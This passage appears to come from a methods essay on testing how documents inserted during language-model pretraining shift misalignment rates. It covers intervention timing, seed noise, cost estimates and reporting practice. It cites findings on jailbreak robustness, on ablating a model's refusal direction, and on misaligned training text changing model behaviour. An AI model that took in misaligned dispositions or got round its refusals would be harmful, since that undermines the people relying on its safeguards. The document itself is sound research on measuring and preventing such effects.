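The saving is worthwhile only if documents added late have much the same effect as documents present from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of safety interventions affects compliance with harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens from a mixture that included FineWeb-Edu. They used the interventions of Maini and colleagues: rewritten harmful pages, refusal conversations and, in some models, harm tags. They introduced these at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and gave the models only safe text until then. Another model trained on safe text throughout.

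The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models started at 20% or 60%, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With the search procedure that avoids continuations likely to lead to a harm tag, starting at 0% worked best. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the best start was again earlier for the search (0%) than for ordinary sampling (about 20%).

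Starting earlier also helped a simple classifier separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, especially when the training data included tags. But against automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, models using the search procedure were much more robust when the interventions started at 20% or 60% than when they started at the beginning.

The study doesn't fully separate timing from quantity, because the models that started on the modified mixture earlier also trained on more of it: 600 billion tokens for a start at 0% of training, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more intervention text didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. However, their error bars for harmful compliance reflect repeated sampling of answers from the same model, so chance differences between training runs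 could explain some of the irregular pattern.

Even the latest start left 40% of training remaining. Tice and colleagues' midtraining was the last 9% of base training, and their continued pretraining was far shorter. So the delayed-start results suggest a delay can be harmless or even helpful, but they don't show that the last few per cent of training can substitute for the whole.

Other evidence suggests that it sometimes can't. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents had opposite effects on the finished assistant depending on whether they were present throughout or only late. A laboratory that used a late crossing to study such text on the open web could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

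Minder and colleagues found that their first-person comments changed choices in moral dilemmas only if the model saw them throughout pretraining. When they disabled the internal direction that a model uses to refuse requests, all their models lost their resistance to jailbreaks, but those with early comments still made the best choices in the dilemmas. A late crossing would miss any effect of this kind.

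Late insertion can also hide an interaction between the inserted documents and the corpus. In continued pretraining, Tice and colleagues made the documents half of the text, and the aligned ones pushed the misalignment rate close to zero on both filtered and unfiltered text. A dose that strong could hide any difference between two corpora. Testing each smaller dose on both corpora costs only about $830 including post-training, or about $130 for base models alone.

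As a compromise, the two models for each corpus could branch earlier, after 60% of pretraining, and the whole crossing would then take about 58,400 hours, or $102,000. Alternatively, a laboratory could run the midtraining version and add one model trained on the filtered corpus with the documents included from the start. This would bring the total to $112,000 and show whether early and late insertion give similar results on that corpus.

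### Why an interaction needs more seeds

If σ is again the standard deviation of the misalignment rate between seeds, and noise is independent across cells, a treatment effect has variance 2σ²/*n* with *n* seeds per cell. An interaction is the difference between two such effects, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*.

The table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, that would be at least twice its standard deviation.

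| Seeds per cell | Treatment effect, σ = 2 | Interaction, σ = 2 | Treatment effect, σ = 4 | Interaction, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.2 |

These thresholds are lenient, because a real difference of exactly that size would pass only about half the time.

An interaction is also likely to be smaller than the effect it modifies. If it is half as large, researchers need eight times as many seeds per cell to measure it with the same relative precision, and 16 times as many runs in total because there are four cells instead of two. Few laboratories could afford this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, and a crossing with one seed per cell can detect only a large interaction.

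Shared checkpoints remove some of the noise, and repeating only the late stage is fairly cheap. Adding two seeds to every cell would raise the cost of the midtraining version from $77,000 to $105,000 and the continued-pretraining version from $71,000 to about $74,000. But the extra seeds can't show whether a model from another pretraining run on the same corpus would have responded differently to the documents. Testing that requires pretraining a second model, which costs $31,500 per corpus.

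### How much seeds vary in practice

Nobody has published σ for a test of AI misalignment like the one Tice and colleagues used, so planners have to borrow estimates from other tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is one source. It covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the runs at each size differ only in their seeds. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was largely stable across seeds, and Tice and colleagues cite this finding to defend their single runs.

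Models of the same size often gave different answers to the same questions even when their overall accuracy was similar. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Similarly, two control runs could both have a misalignment rate of 45% but misbehave in different scenarios. Researchers should therefore avoid drawing conclusions from a few striking scenarios in a single model.

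Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers on the benchmarks, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. If one run in five failed like this, a crossed design with one run in each of four conditions would have a 59% chance of including at least one bad run. The rate across all 50 runs was one in 25, which would lower that chance to 15%. Checking the loss curves requires no extra runs and can catch some of these failures.

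Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly written tests rather than real differences between the models. These tests are the closest they came to measuring dispositions, so stable ability scores are weak evidence that misalignment rates are stable too. Tice and colleagues at least use many scenarios, which should remove some of the noise of a small test.

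*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained three seeds of a one-billion-parameter model on each of 25 corpora. On most tasks, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. If misalignment rates vary as much between seeds, an interaction would have to reach 8 percentage points to stand out from the noise with one seed per cell.

A laboratory that can't afford more seeds can get a rough warning of noise between runs from the checkpoints it already has. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). So if a model's misalignment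 rate swings by several points from one late checkpoint to the next, researchers should distrust a small difference between models. Steady checkpoints are weaker evidence that a difference is real, because the correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large. Researchers should also save checkpoints often near the end of training. Tice and colleagues tested theirs every 2,000 steps, which gives only about six in all of midtraining.

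### Small runs as a guide to larger ones

The most obvious way to afford more seeds is to train smaller models. Minder and colleagues report that pretraining took 790 GPU-hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, a full crossing with one seed would cost about $5,500 with the smaller model and $44,000 with the larger, before post-training. Three seeds per cell with the larger model would cost $132,000, slightly less than a single-seed crossing with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

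Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well small models predict larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for ability by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million parameters to one billion, on corpora that included FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and several variants of DCLM. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that scored better with 150 million parameters also scored better with one billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes did no better for the same amount of compute.

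The 80% figure is an average over very different tasks. Tiny models were enough to rank corpora on school science, while on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, even models close to the target size were barely useful. Predictions were best when scores varied little between seeds or widely between corpora. Heineman and colleagues combine these two conditions in a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the spread of scores across models by the variation between late checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in how reliably small models ranked corpora.

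On two programming benchmarks, small models almost never produced a correct program, so their accuracy was useless for ranking corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct program, the small models' scores ranked about 80% of pairs of corpora correctly. This is another reason to record probabilities when testing small models' dispositions.

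Learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, can also reverse a comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Using the same settings for two corpora therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a crossing, the setting might suit FineWeb-Edu better than FineWeb, which could change both the control's rate and its response to added documents. Running a small crossing at two learning rates would show whether the interaction depends on learning rate.

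Wang and colleagues recommend training small models at a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 ways of preparing data by how well the resulting models predicted held-out text. With the low rate, the small models' rankings agreed closely with those of one-billion-parameter models whose settings the team had tuned for each dataset. A small model trained this way may learn too little to answer questions about AI conduct, so the method is more useful for comparing corpora than for measuring dispositions.

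All three studies of small runs measure ability or prediction, and none compares corpora using models larger than one billion parameters. They also test which corpus is better, whereas a crossing tests whether an intervention's effect differs between corpora, and that difference is smaller and noisier. Effects on dispositions can grow with scale, so a null result from a small model shouldn't end the investigation.

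### An order for spending the money

A small laboratory can begin without training anything, because Magnusson and colleagues released their models, including 75 with one billion parameters (25 corpora with three seeds each). Running a disposition test on these would give a first estimate of σ and show whether the choice of corpus affects the misalignment rate. Some of the corpora form useful pairs, such as a mixture of web text before and after DCLM's classifier selected the top 10%. Because the models are small, the test should compare the probabilities they assign to the two written-out answers instead of asking them to choose a letter.

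The next step is to continue training one such pair, with and without the added documents, for a billion tokens per run. With three seeds per cell, this takes 12 short runs, or about 63 GPU-hours and $110 at the larger models' cost per operation. A clear interaction would justify a larger crossed experiment. If there is none, the laboratory will still have learned how noisy its test is and how many seeds it needs.

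If the main experiment tests whether the filter changes an intervention's effect, three seeds per cell with 3-billion-parameter models are probably better value than one seed per cell with 6.9-billion-parameter models, provided the smaller models understand the scenarios. The late crossing is the better choice for a developer who plans to add documents near the end of training, because it matches that plan and leaves money for several doses. If the experiment only tests whether a kind of text can affect dispositions, one corpus is enough, and a second seed is a better use of money than a second corpus.

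### What to report

Readers need seven pieces of information to judge how far a result depends on its baseline corpus:

- **The exact corpus.** Give the version, date and any further deduplication, along with the quality filter's threshold.
- **Retention of the relevant genres.** State what share of AI news, fiction, essays and forum arguments survived the quality filter, and how many pages the team labelled to find out.
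- **Classifier scores of the added documents.** Report them by genre, with the share that would have passed the filter.
- **What replaced removed text.** Say whether the team repeated other documents, substituted similar ones, masked the loss or trained on less text.
- **Raw rates in every cell.** Print the misalignment rate of every model before and after post-training, as well as the differences between them.
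- **The number of seeds.** Separate full training runs from repeats of a late stage, and both from variation between prompts or sampled answers.
- **A claim limited to the baselines tested.** "These documents lowered the misalignment rate on FineWeb-Edu" is a claim that one corpus can support.
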